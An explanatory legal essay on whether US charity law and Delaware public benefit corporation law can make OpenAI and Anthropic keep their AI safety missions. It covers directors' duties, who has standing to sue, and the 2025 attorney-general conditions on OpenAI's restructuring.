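# Charity Law and Benefit-Corporation Law as Ways to Enforce AI Safety Missions

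## What charity law and benefit-corporation law require of directors

Charity law and benefit-corporation law are two areas of American state law that hold an organization's directors to a stated public aim. They now matter for artificial intelligence because two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote such aims into their founding documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has no parent charity. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Their directors must balance that benefit, stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of the people the company affects.

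Both companies have also published safety promises, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when they find any. Whether a court would enforce those promises depends on what duties the directors owe, and to whom. Delaware law mostly determines those duties, because directors' duties follow the law of the state where a company is incorporated, and both companies are incorporated in Delaware.

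### A purpose in place of owners

A nonprofit corporation has directors, officers and a certificate of incorporation, as a business does. It can charge for its services and run a surplus. But it has no shareholders or other owners, and nobody may keep its profits for themselves.

Stephen Marks set up a foundation to fund scholarships and other good causes, and was its only director when he died in 2022. His widow later gave away about $80,000 in its name, then asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to backdate her election as director so that the gifts would be valid. In *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026), a magistrate recommended refusing her request because Marks had never held any interest in the foundation's assets that his estate could inherit, and she was not among the people whom the statute allows to request such a correction.

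A charity has a charitable purpose rather than owners, as a business has. This purpose is the public aim stated in its founding document, and its directors must pursue it and its assets must serve it. OpenAI's purpose is unusually broad. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that campaigned against the company's restructuring, quotes the articles of incorporation, under which the nonprofit exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not for "the private gain of any person". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI had also pledged that its "assets are irrevocably dedicated" to this purpose, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

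As ICNL's *An Introduction to the Law and Regulation of Non-Profit Organizations* explains, state courts and regulators enforce the original terms of a charitable gift, including its purpose, even when they believe another use would benefit the public more.

The board of Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital in New York wanted to close the hospital, sell its buildings to a cancer center and a property developer, and put the proceeds into diagnostic and treatment centers in Harlem and Brooklyn. State law required the board to satisfy a judge that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote the corporation's own purposes. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, found that the board had shown neither. The cancer center's plans for the building were "extremely worthwhile" but irrelevant, because the test concerned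 the seller's use of the money. The board had decided to sell first and then hired consultants to justify the new plan. It had also dismissed an offer from another hospital group to keep the hospital open, cover its losses for five years and invest up to $15 million.

A charity's purpose can become obsolete, as when a fund for the victims of a disease outlasts the disease. Courts can then apply a doctrine called cy pres ("as near as possible"), which Brody (2004) describes as a safety valve for circumstances the donor did not foresee. When a restriction has become pointless or impossible to carry out, a judge may modify the trust, traditionally by asking what the donor would have wanted had he known. The board cannot do this itself, and the doctrine does not obviously help a charity whose purpose still makes sense but has become expensive or makes it harder to raise capital. However, cy pres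 developed in trust law, and a charity organized as a corporation can usually also amend its certificate. States differ on how far the money it already holds remains tied to the old purpose.

### Care, loyalty and the argument over obedience

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it two main duties, care and loyalty. *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), the law firm Foley & Lardner's commentary on the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, gives the usual definitions. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves reasonably of the material facts before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Delaware applies largely the same statute, and the same duties, to nonprofits.

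Charities have no stockholders, so the American Law Institute ties directors' duty of loyalty to the charity's purposes. The Institute is a body of judges, practitioners and academics whose "Restatements" of the law carry weight with courts. Under its rule, a director must act in good faith and do what she reasonably believes is best for the charity "in light of its purposes" (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025, *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*). Under the Institute's commentary, directors owe their duties to those purposes and not to any particular person (reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog, *Restatement of the Law*). Loyalty to a charity can therefore mean shutting it down if another charity would serve the purpose better.

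According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), directors owe the duty even when the nonprofit's purpose is as vague as benefiting humankind, and they need even more discipline when it controls a for-profit subsidiary that is economically larger than the nonprofit itself.

Aprill and Horwitz distinguish two ways a director can be disloyal to a charity. She can take a personal benefit at its expense, or she can let an allegiance elsewhere, say to a related company on whose board she also sits, influence her decisions for the charity. They write that state enforcers concentrate on the first kind, self-dealing, perhaps because it is far easier to identify and prosecute. OpenAI's structure invites the second kind of disloyalty. As of September 2026, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the PBC, according to Not For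 Private Gain's *Update* (2026).

Some lawyers add a third duty, the duty of obedience, which requires directors to stay faithful to the purpose in the founding document and to keep the organization within the law. Palmiter (2011), in *Duty of Obedience*, traced it to the doctrine of ultra vires, under which a corporation had no power to act outside its charter and directors who let it do so could be personally liable for the loss. The duty fell out of use for businesses once courts began to focus on directors' care and loyalty instead of the corporation's powers. Palmiter found that no Delaware court had ever invoked it for a for-profit company. The duty survived for nonprofits. The judge in the New York hospital case considered it "axiomatic" that a charity's board must ensure the mission is carried out, and called this obligation the "duty of obedience".

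Not everyone accepts the label "obedience." The Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, a template that many states have followed, omits it, apparently on the assumption that the duties of care and loyalty are enough. According to *Nonprofit Governance*, a draft of the American Law Institute's principles for nonprofits also did "not employ the terminology." One objection is that a duty of obedience could tie a charity to the needs of its founder's day. The reply, which Palmiter takes from the law professor Linda Sugin and others, is that care and loyalty as business law defines them require directors to be diligent and avoid self-dealing, and a board could do both while drifting away from its mission. That seems logically right. In Delaware, however, the name matters less, because the state's highest court arrived at something very similar without using it.

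### What a Delaware court does with a charity's decisions

*Oberly v. Kirby*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1991, concerned a charitable foundation run by Fred Kirby and endowed by his grandfather with a five-and-dime fortune. The foundation's members elected its directors. Its certificate required at least three members, but for eleven years Kirby was the only one. In 1984 he secretly appointed his wife and four children as members. Two years later they voted his three siblings off the board.

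Kirby was also chairman of Alleghany, whose stock made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. In 1985 the foundation swapped 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares that Alleghany owned, so Kirby had an interest on both sides of the deal. The siblings sued to get their seats back. Delaware's attorney general joined them and also challenged the swap.

The court applied the business judgment rule, under which courts generally defer to an informed, good-faith decision by directors with no personal stake in it. The rule protects charity directors as well as business directors. But the court added that because a charity exists for a limited purpose, its directors owe a "special duty" to further its aims and protect its property. They act ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers, if they do something that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those aims. This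 amounts to the duty of obedience, though the court did not call it that. Not For Private Gain, written by critics of OpenAI, argued that ending the nonprofit's control over the company would fail this test.

The attorney general lost on every count. Kirby had violated the foundation's certificate for eleven years by leaving vacancies unfilled, but he had since filled them, so the claim was moot. He had also deceived his siblings, but nobody proved that the deception had cost the foundation money or earned him any.

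The court closely scrutinized only the share swap. All the directors owned Alleghany stock, so the business judgment rule did not protect them and they had to show entire fairness, which covers both the price and the conduct of the negotiations. They succeeded because the foundation was under pressure from federal tax law to sell, any other buyer would have wanted a discount, and the foundation got the market price. The attorney general had asked the court to apply trust law, which nearly bans self-dealing. The court declined, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust also chooses the corporation's "far more flexible and adaptable" rules.

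Under this precedent, directors of a Delaware charity can expect courts to question them closely when their own money is involved, and to give them considerable deference when the complaint is that they misjudged what the mission needed. The New York hospital's board did not get that deference, because it needed a judge's approval before it could sell. The plaintiffs challenging Kirby's conduct had to prove a threat to the foundation, and could not.

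### The attorney general stands in for the public

Stockholders watch a company's directors because their own money is at risk. A charity has nobody in that position, as the New York Supreme Court pointed out in the hospital case, and if it has no members, its board picks its own successors. The law instead relies on state attorneys general, nearly all of whom have a power called parens patriae to oversee charitable trusts and the people who run them. Brody traces this role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country.

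In *Oberly*, the court reasoned that a charitable corporation's beneficiaries are in roughly the same position as a business's stockholders, except that the attorney general has to act for them. If she does not challenge a conflicted transaction, she in effect ratifies it on their behalf. The attorney general at the time objected that this left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting the beneficiaries' interests, and that a stricter rule against self-dealing would still need the same official to enforce it.

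A charity's beneficiaries are normally a recognizable class, such as a hospital's patients or a university's students, but OpenAI's are everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the people Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents in the matter as "all of humanity".

California's attorney general has a parallel power, which extends to charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025 and called the MOU here, is based on that power. The MOU also commits the nonprofit's directors to act with loyalty and care to further the mission, as Delaware law already requires.

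Aprill and Horwitz warn that state attorneys general may lack the resources to enforce existing law, and few other people are allowed to sue in their place.

### The Delaware PBC statute, step by step

Delaware's provisions on public benefit corporations (PBCs) took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC has stockholders, can pay dividends and follows ordinary corporation law except where a few special sections change it. The current text is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

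Section 362 requires the certificate of incorporation to identify "one or more specific public benefits to be promoted by the corporation". It defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, and its examples include artistic and technological effects. According to Anthropic's outside counsel (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*), the company's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it. Neither mission is "specific" in the everyday sense, which makes it harder to show that directors have neglected it.

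Under the balancing duty in Section 365(a), the board must weigh three things against one another as it runs the company: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's actions materially affect, and the public benefit in the certificate. Those materially affected could include employees, users and, for an AI developer, people who have never used the product. The section does not weight or rank the three.

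Section 365(b) makes the balancing duty easy to satisfy. Directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by what the company does. Toward the company and its stockholders, a director meets the duty if she informed herself, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that every sensible person would reject. A plaintiff would have to show that the decision failed one of these tests, and few decisions to release a product would fail the last one. Only stockholders with a minimum holding may bring the claim.

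Amendments in 2020 further narrowed directors' exposure. Under what is now section 365(c), owning stock in the PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances the competing interests. This matters at AI companies, where a director's shares may be worth a great deal and depend for their value on the launch under discussion.

The 2020 amendments also changed the rules on directors' personal liability. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance properly does not count as disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Before 2020, a company had to write this protection into its certificate; now it applies by default. A company can still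 use its certificate to expose directors to damages for neglecting the mission. If it doesn't, and its certificate contains the usual excusing provision, a successful plaintiff might win an order to change course but probably not money from the directors.

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore both chooses the standards and judges the company by them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own certificate or bylaws require that.

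### Having to pursue a purpose and having to weigh it

Suppose a new model is ready, the safety staff want three more months of testing, and the delay would make a fundraising round fail. The directors of a PBC may openly treat the investors' loss as a reason to release the model. If they have read the safety staff's case, have no conflict of interest and reach a defensible conclusion, they have met the requirements of section 365. A charity's directors may not weigh investors' returns as an end in themselves. They would have to conclude that releasing now serves the charitable purpose, perhaps because the money will pay for research that benefits everyone.

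A court might well defer to that conclusion too, so both forms can permit the same decision in a single case. But the law allows the two boards to act for different reasons, so emails and minutes that reveal those reasons could hurt a charity's board where they would not hurt a PBC's. An attorney general also oversees the charity's board on behalf of the public, while only stockholders oversee the PBC's board, and they can later vote to drop the company's benefit status.

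Anthropic's own lawyers say the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue profit and mission together, which describes a permission rather than a duty. OpenAI's critics objected to this. Not For Private Gain told the two attorneys general in 2025 that the old structure ranked all commercial interests below the mission and let them enforce that ranking, whereas a PBC would by default have no enforceable obligation to put the mission first. The critics were right about the text of section 365. The MOU makes one exception to the default by requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

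Neither body of law mentions safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers make their most concrete promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards or halts follow at set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, provides for halting further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability in areas such as cyberattack. Ordinarily no other party has signed or paid for such a promise, so there is no contract to sue on, and the people who adopted the policy can rewrite it or leave it out of date. OpenAI committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026 the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new structure. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework,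 which applies mostly to models it deploys externally and makes outside testing optional. Violating that document can bring penalties under SB 53, a California law on AI safety. To enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, a plaintiff would need some other legal basis, and the obvious candidates are the charitable purpose and the balancing duty.

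## Who is allowed to sue

Someone who thinks that OpenAI's nonprofit has abandoned its charitable purpose, or that Anthropic's directors have neglected the public benefit in the company's charter, can sue only if they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. If a plaintiff lacks standing, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the directors did anything wrong.

Only larger stockholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. The rules on who besides the attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's purpose vary by state. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates mainly in California, and the two states' rules differ.

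### The attorney general

Howard Hughes, the industrialist, founded a medical research charity in Delaware in 1953 and became its sole Trustee, with full control. He died in 1976 without naming a successor. An executive committee took over, and in 1978 it amended the charity's certificate to abolish the office of Trustee and keep the Trustee's powers for itself. Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who was administering Hughes's estate in Delaware, sued to settle who should be in charge.

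Marvel, the head of the Court of Chancery, dismissed Lummis from the case in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979). Hughes had no financial interest in the institute for his estate to inherit, and his power to appoint its officers ended with his death. Lummis also relied on an old common-law right of founders and their heirs to oversee a charity. Marvel considered that right obsolete, partly because heirs may be hard to find, or hostile to an institution that received their relatives' money. He concluded that the attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts". The court restated this rule in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984).

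Under the rule, people can still sue to defend their own rights. Fred Kirby's siblings, for example, could sue to recover their seats on the family foundation's board.

California's attorney general can seek an injunction or damages for a breach of charitable trust, challenge self-dealing by directors, and ask a court to remove a director for fraud or gross abuse of authority. Until 1980, the state's statutes on these suits named no other plaintiff, but the California Supreme Court had already allowed others to sue.

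### Directors, officers and members

In 1961 most of the trustees of a California college of osteopathy decided that the college should seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and concluded that it would not harm the public interest, and had not given the three permission to sue. The majority argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case.

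In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) ruled for the California Supreme Court that the three trustees could sue. Trustees are few, are responsible for running the charity, and are the people most likely to notice a breach. An attorney general may never hear of it, or may be too busy to act unless the public harm is serious. Traynor added that the attorney general had wrongly asked whether the plan would harm the public instead of whether it fitted the college's purpose. An official reviewing an AI charity could make the same mistake by asking whether the company's products are useful.

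California's legislature wrote a wider rule into its Nonprofit Corporation Law of 1978. Under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, these plaintiffs may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer or a director;
- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back);
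- the attorney general, or a private person to whom the attorney general grants "relator" status.

Section 5233, on self-dealing, has a similar list but leaves out people who have only an interest in the assets. It also requires private plaintiffs to join the attorney general as a party.

The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023) that a charity director who sues her fellow directors can continue the case after losing her seat. Debra Turner had sued the other directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation over their handling of a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. Six months later, the four defendants re-elected one another but not her. Without the court's rule, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it.

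However, a director must still be on the board when she files. Some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 resigned after he returned. To sue as directors under California's statutes, they would have had to file before leaving. Elon Musk, a co-founder, left the board in 2018, so he could not sue as a director when he filed his case in 2024. The court dismissed three claims that he brought on the nonprofit's behalf, according to OpenAI (2026), and he had to rely on his donations instead.

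Delaware law is less favorable to suits by directors. In a ruling that the Delaware Supreme Court quotes in *Schoon v. Smith*, the Court of Chancery found that the state's law "does not recognize the right of a director" to sue on the corporation's behalf. That case concerned a for-profit company, whose stockholders could sue instead. A charity usually has no such substitute, which is a reason to let its directors sue, but *Wier*'s language about the attorney general's exclusive power weighs against this.

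California allows a charity's officers to sue, but a head of safety who objects to a release may not be one, because a senior position at a company does not make someone an officer of the charity that controls it. OpenAI, for example, moved all its employees from the nonprofit to its for-profit subsidiary after creating the subsidiary in 2019.

Members matter less because a charity need not have any. In California, a member who sues in the charity's name must have been a member when the disputed transaction took place. She must also have asked the board to act first, or explain why she did not.

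### Whether California's list covers OpenAI

OpenAI (2025) argued in Musk's case that section 5142 does not apply to its nonprofit because Delaware chartered it. The section covers breaches at a "corporation", which the code defines as one organized under California's own nonprofit law. The definition has exceptions, but OpenAI said none applied. Another section lists the rules that out-of-state nonprofits must follow, and section 5142 is not among them. According to OpenAI, no court had ever applied section 5142 to a corporation from another state. The company also invoked the internal affairs doctrine, under which only one state, normally the state of incorporation, regulates how a corporation governs itself.

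The federal judge in the case, Gonzalez Rogers (2026), disagreed. She wrote in a footnote to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the internal affairs doctrine gives way when another state has a closer connection to the dispute. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main operations there, and allegedly breached its duties there.

This is useful but limited authority for a future plaintiff. The footnote answers the internal-affairs argument but does not analyze the statutory definitions, which seem to be OpenAI's stronger point. California courts also need not follow a federal trial judge's reading of California law. The order does not mention section 5233, but that section is in the same part of the code, so a director suing over self-dealing at OpenAI would probably face the same argument about definitions.

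### Donors and people with a special interest

Courts disagree about whether donors can sue. In *Herzog v. University of Bridgeport*, the Connecticut Supreme Court held that a donor could not sue a university for ignoring the conditions attached to a gift. Two judges dissented, objecting that a charity could now double-cross a donor "with impunity unless an elected attorney general does something about it", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity*.

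In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over the conditions of its gift. The donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery to support basic research. If UCLA failed to meet the conditions, the money would go to another medical school. UCLA accepted the gift but did not hire anyone qualified for the chair. The court held that the attorney general's power did not take away the donor's right to sue "in this type of case".

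Twenty years later, OpenAI and Musk disagreed about which donors the UCLA decision protects. OpenAI read it as protecting only donors who kept the right to take their gift back. Judge Gonzalez Rogers answered that UCLA's donor had no such right, since the money would have gone to another school rather than back to the donor.

The American Law Institute has also changed its position on whether a "settlor", the person who creates a charitable trust, can sue to enforce it. Under its second Restatement of trust law, from 1959, a settlor could not sue merely as settlor. The third, from 2012, lists settlors among the permitted plaintiffs. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule. OpenAI objected that no California court had endorsed the change. It quoted a 2005 article by Iris Goodwin, who found that nearly all modern American authorities deny donors standing unless they expressly kept a right to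 recover the gift. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School expressed the traditional view to Fortune (2025), saying that without a binding contract, a donor can't control a nonprofit any more than a parent can control a grown child's choice of career.

Even under the third Restatement, a donor can enforce a gift as a trust only if its purpose was more specific than the charity's general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers treated this requirement as fairly easy to meet. She noted that a donation to a hospital "to support medical research" would meet it, although a research hospital already does medical research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source.

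On that reasoning, a donor who gave an AI nonprofit money specifically for safety research might have a claim if the charity spent it on products. But the trial did not test this theory. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that the judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Donors have worse prospects in Delaware, where *Wier* held that a donor who has given up all interest in the money has no standing to challenge how the charity uses it.

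People who are neither donors nor directors can sue if they have a "special interest" in a charity, meaning a stake that sets them apart from the general public, but it is hard to qualify. A Connecticut appeals court denied standing to an heir, alumni donors and students who sued Yale (the case is reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*). Pennsylvania's highest court also denied standing to alumni of the Milton Hershey School. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, a much less distinct group than Yale's students, so it is difficult to see how anyone could claim a special interest merely as a beneficiary.

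### Relators, employees and users

A relator is a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked California's attorney general for this status, and his office refused in April 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), supervising deputy Caitlin Noble wrote that the request did not serve the public interest. Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, whereas a relator generally has no personal stake. When Musk's side asked again, Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

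Relator suits can therefore help when an attorney general wants to act but lacks the lawyers or money, but not when the attorney general does not think there is a case. The preference for relators without a personal stake also rules out some of the people with the most reason to pay for a long lawsuit, such as competitors.

Ordinary employees and users do not appear on California's lists. They can sue over wrongs done to themselves, such as an unlawful dismissal or an injury caused by a product, but a court can compensate them without deciding whether the nonprofit has followed its purpose. To enforce the purpose itself, they have to persuade someone else to act. An employee could give evidence to the attorney general, for example. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has written to California's attorney general urging an investigation of OpenAI (Public Citizen, *New Musk Lawsuit Provides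 Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*).

### Stockholders and the 2% rule

PBC law doesn't help employees and users either, since section 365(b) gives them no claim on the directors. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue over the company's mission. He said the PBC form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

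Section 367 of the Delaware Code also excludes most stockholders. To sue over the balancing duty, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Several stockholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum.

Open Casebook points out that an ordinary Delaware corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The earlier PBC rule in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, so a small stockholder could argue that it did not stop her from suing in her own name. A 2020 amendment closed that possible gap by extending the minimum to "any other type of action".

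For the largest AI developers, 2% is an enormous holding. At Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, it comes to about $19.3 billion. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), it is about $17 billion. If OpenAI employees with $10 million of stock each wanted to sue together, they would need about 1,700 people. (These sums assume that every share is worth the same. A company with several classes of stock may differ somewhat, because the 2% test counts shares rather than dollars.)

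Before a company lists its shares, then, only investors, founders or early backers with very large stakes, or big groups of smaller holders, can sue. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and employees share the remaining 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. In 2024, Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, in non-voting shares. Section 367 refers to "outstanding shares" and does not mention voting rights, so owners of non-voting shares seem to qualify if they hold enough of them.

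Most of these investors bought their shares to make money, so they would have little reason to sue a board for neglecting safety and might prefer to sue it for neglecting profit. Section 365 allows either complaint. The 2% rule therefore also protects a cautious board from small investors angry about a delayed release.

The OpenAI Foundation is the exception, since its purpose is the mission. But it appoints the company's board and could replace the directors without going to court. And because the two boards overlap almost completely, most of the Foundation's directors would be suing themselves. The attorneys general could try to overcome this by arguing that the Foundation breaches its charitable purpose if it fails to use its rights as a stockholder.

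If either company listed on a stock exchange, plaintiffs would need only $2 million of its stock, or about 0.0002% of the company at the valuations above. (2% of the shares is the lower threshold only for listed companies worth less than $100 million.) Pension funds, university endowments, many wealthy individuals and long-serving employees with valuable shares could qualify alone. Smaller investors could pool their holdings, as twenty employees with $100,000 each might do, or an advocacy group could organize them. A listing may increase the pressure on directors to make money, but it would also let far more people challenge them for neglecting the public benefit.

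Other limits would remain. Section 367 expressly preserves the usual conditions for derivative suits, including section 327, which requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the disputed events happened. A campaigner who bought $2 million of shares after a dangerous release could not bring a derivative suit over that release. Any damages in a derivative suit also go to the company, and directors who merely balanced competing interests badly will probably owe none, so a lawyer has little reason to take the case for a share of the winnings.

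The ownership minimum applies only to suits over the balancing duty. A stockholder with a single share can presumably still bring an ordinary derivative claim, for example that directors enriched themselves at the company's expense. Such a claim might sometimes be an easier way to challenge a decision that also harmed the mission.

### One enforcer or many

The main argument for restricting standing is that charities would otherwise face too many lawsuits. Marvel quoted a leading treatise on trusts, according to which a charity's beneficiaries are usually a large and shifting group, few of whom can prove they will personally receive anything. If any of them could sue, trustees might spend their time and the charity's money on "unreasonable and vexatious litigation". A single public official can instead decide which complaints justify a lawsuit.

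Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the concern. He had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was suing to slow down a rival, which Musk denied. A court cannot easily tell whether a donor is suing to protect a charity's mission or to hurt a competitor, especially when the donor has both motives.

Private suits can also disrupt agreements that an attorney general has made. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The Next Web noted that this would have made it uncertain whether California could still enforce the safety conditions it had obtained in return for letting the restructuring proceed. A company has less reason to offer concessions to an attorney general if someone else can reopen the deal.

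Another objection is that legislatures, not courts, should decide who can sue. Justice McComb, who dissented in *Holt*, thought that California's legislature had given the job of enforcement to the attorney general alone, and that the court should not change this when the legislature had not. California has since answered this objection by passing its 1978 law, but the objection might still persuade Delaware's courts.

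The first argument against relying on a single enforcer is its limited capacity. California had more than 110,000 registered charities in 2021, with assets of over $850 billion. In *Turner*, the state's attorney general told the court that he could not "work alone" and lacked the "intimate knowledge" that directors have of how charities use their assets. Guerrero relied on this to conclude that Turner could continue her case.

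The number of charities an attorney general oversees matters less for OpenAI than for a neglected local foundation. At an $852 billion valuation, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is worth about $220 billion, roughly a quarter of what all of California's registered charities held in 2021, so an attorney general is unlikely to overlook it. Getting inside information is the bigger problem. An attorney general can learn from the news that OpenAI has released a model, but might not know that safety staff had asked for another month of testing, or that a director had objected, unless someone inside the organization tells them.

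Attorneys general can also make mistakes or have political reasons not to act. In *Holt*, the attorney general investigated the complaint but asked the wrong legal question. The Connecticut dissenters worried about leaving donors dependent on an elected official. Similar worries have led campaigners to seek broader standing to challenge sales of nonprofit hospitals to for-profit companies, so that citizens can sue when an attorney general will not. An official who has approved a deal may also be reluctant to say later that it harmed the charity.

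California compromises by letting directors and officers sue but not the general public. This adds only a few potential plaintiffs, all of them well informed, and keeps the attorney general informed and able to take part. At a charity with an independent board, this would address both sides' concerns well. At OpenAI, though, nearly all the directors who could sue also help run the company they would be challenging, so in practice enforcing its charitable purpose falls mostly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

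## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for about 20 conditions. In the recapitalization, investors gave up capped rights to the profits of a company that the nonprofit managed and received ordinary stock in the new OpenAI Group PBC. Several of the conditions deal directly with safety and are stricter than the PBC statute. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's are in a parallel Statement of No Objection.

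### From giving up control to keeping it

When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it capped investors' returns and reserved any profit above the caps for the nonprofit. In late 2024, according to The Fletcher School, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business without caps. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority stockholder and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

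Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review on 9 October in response to news of the plan. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was also investigating. Outside groups, including Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, pressed both to refuse. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days later, OpenAI (2025) presented the new plan as continuity, saying that a nonprofit had always controlled the company and would continue to.

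Critics replied that control was not enough, because the PBC's directors would still owe only the balancing duty. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May that OpenAI could change that duty in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the certificate should also define safe AGI, because it is public and would make the commitments durable. The attorneys general eventually obtained a change to the directors' duties, but only for decisions on safety and security.

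In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board. In the letter, quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, they told the board that the charitable mission itself required OpenAI to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement.

### The mission and the Charter

Under paragraph 3 of the MOU, the PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, whose certificate of incorporation commits it "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A PBC can choose its own public benefit, and in 2024 OpenAI had not promised that the new company would adopt this one.

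The mission does not mention safety. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that the company had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. It quotes Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who expects it to be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, explains that the changing statements come from the nonprofit's annual tax returns. The tax authority can use these statements to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. The MOU, however, relies on the certificate, and the words that Not For Private Gain quoted from it in April 2025, six months before the recapitalization, did not include "safely" either.

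Jennings's office reads safety into the purpose anyway, describing the mission in its announcement as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. That helps to answer Ebrahim, but the mission still gives a judge no standard for deciding whether a particular release was safe enough.

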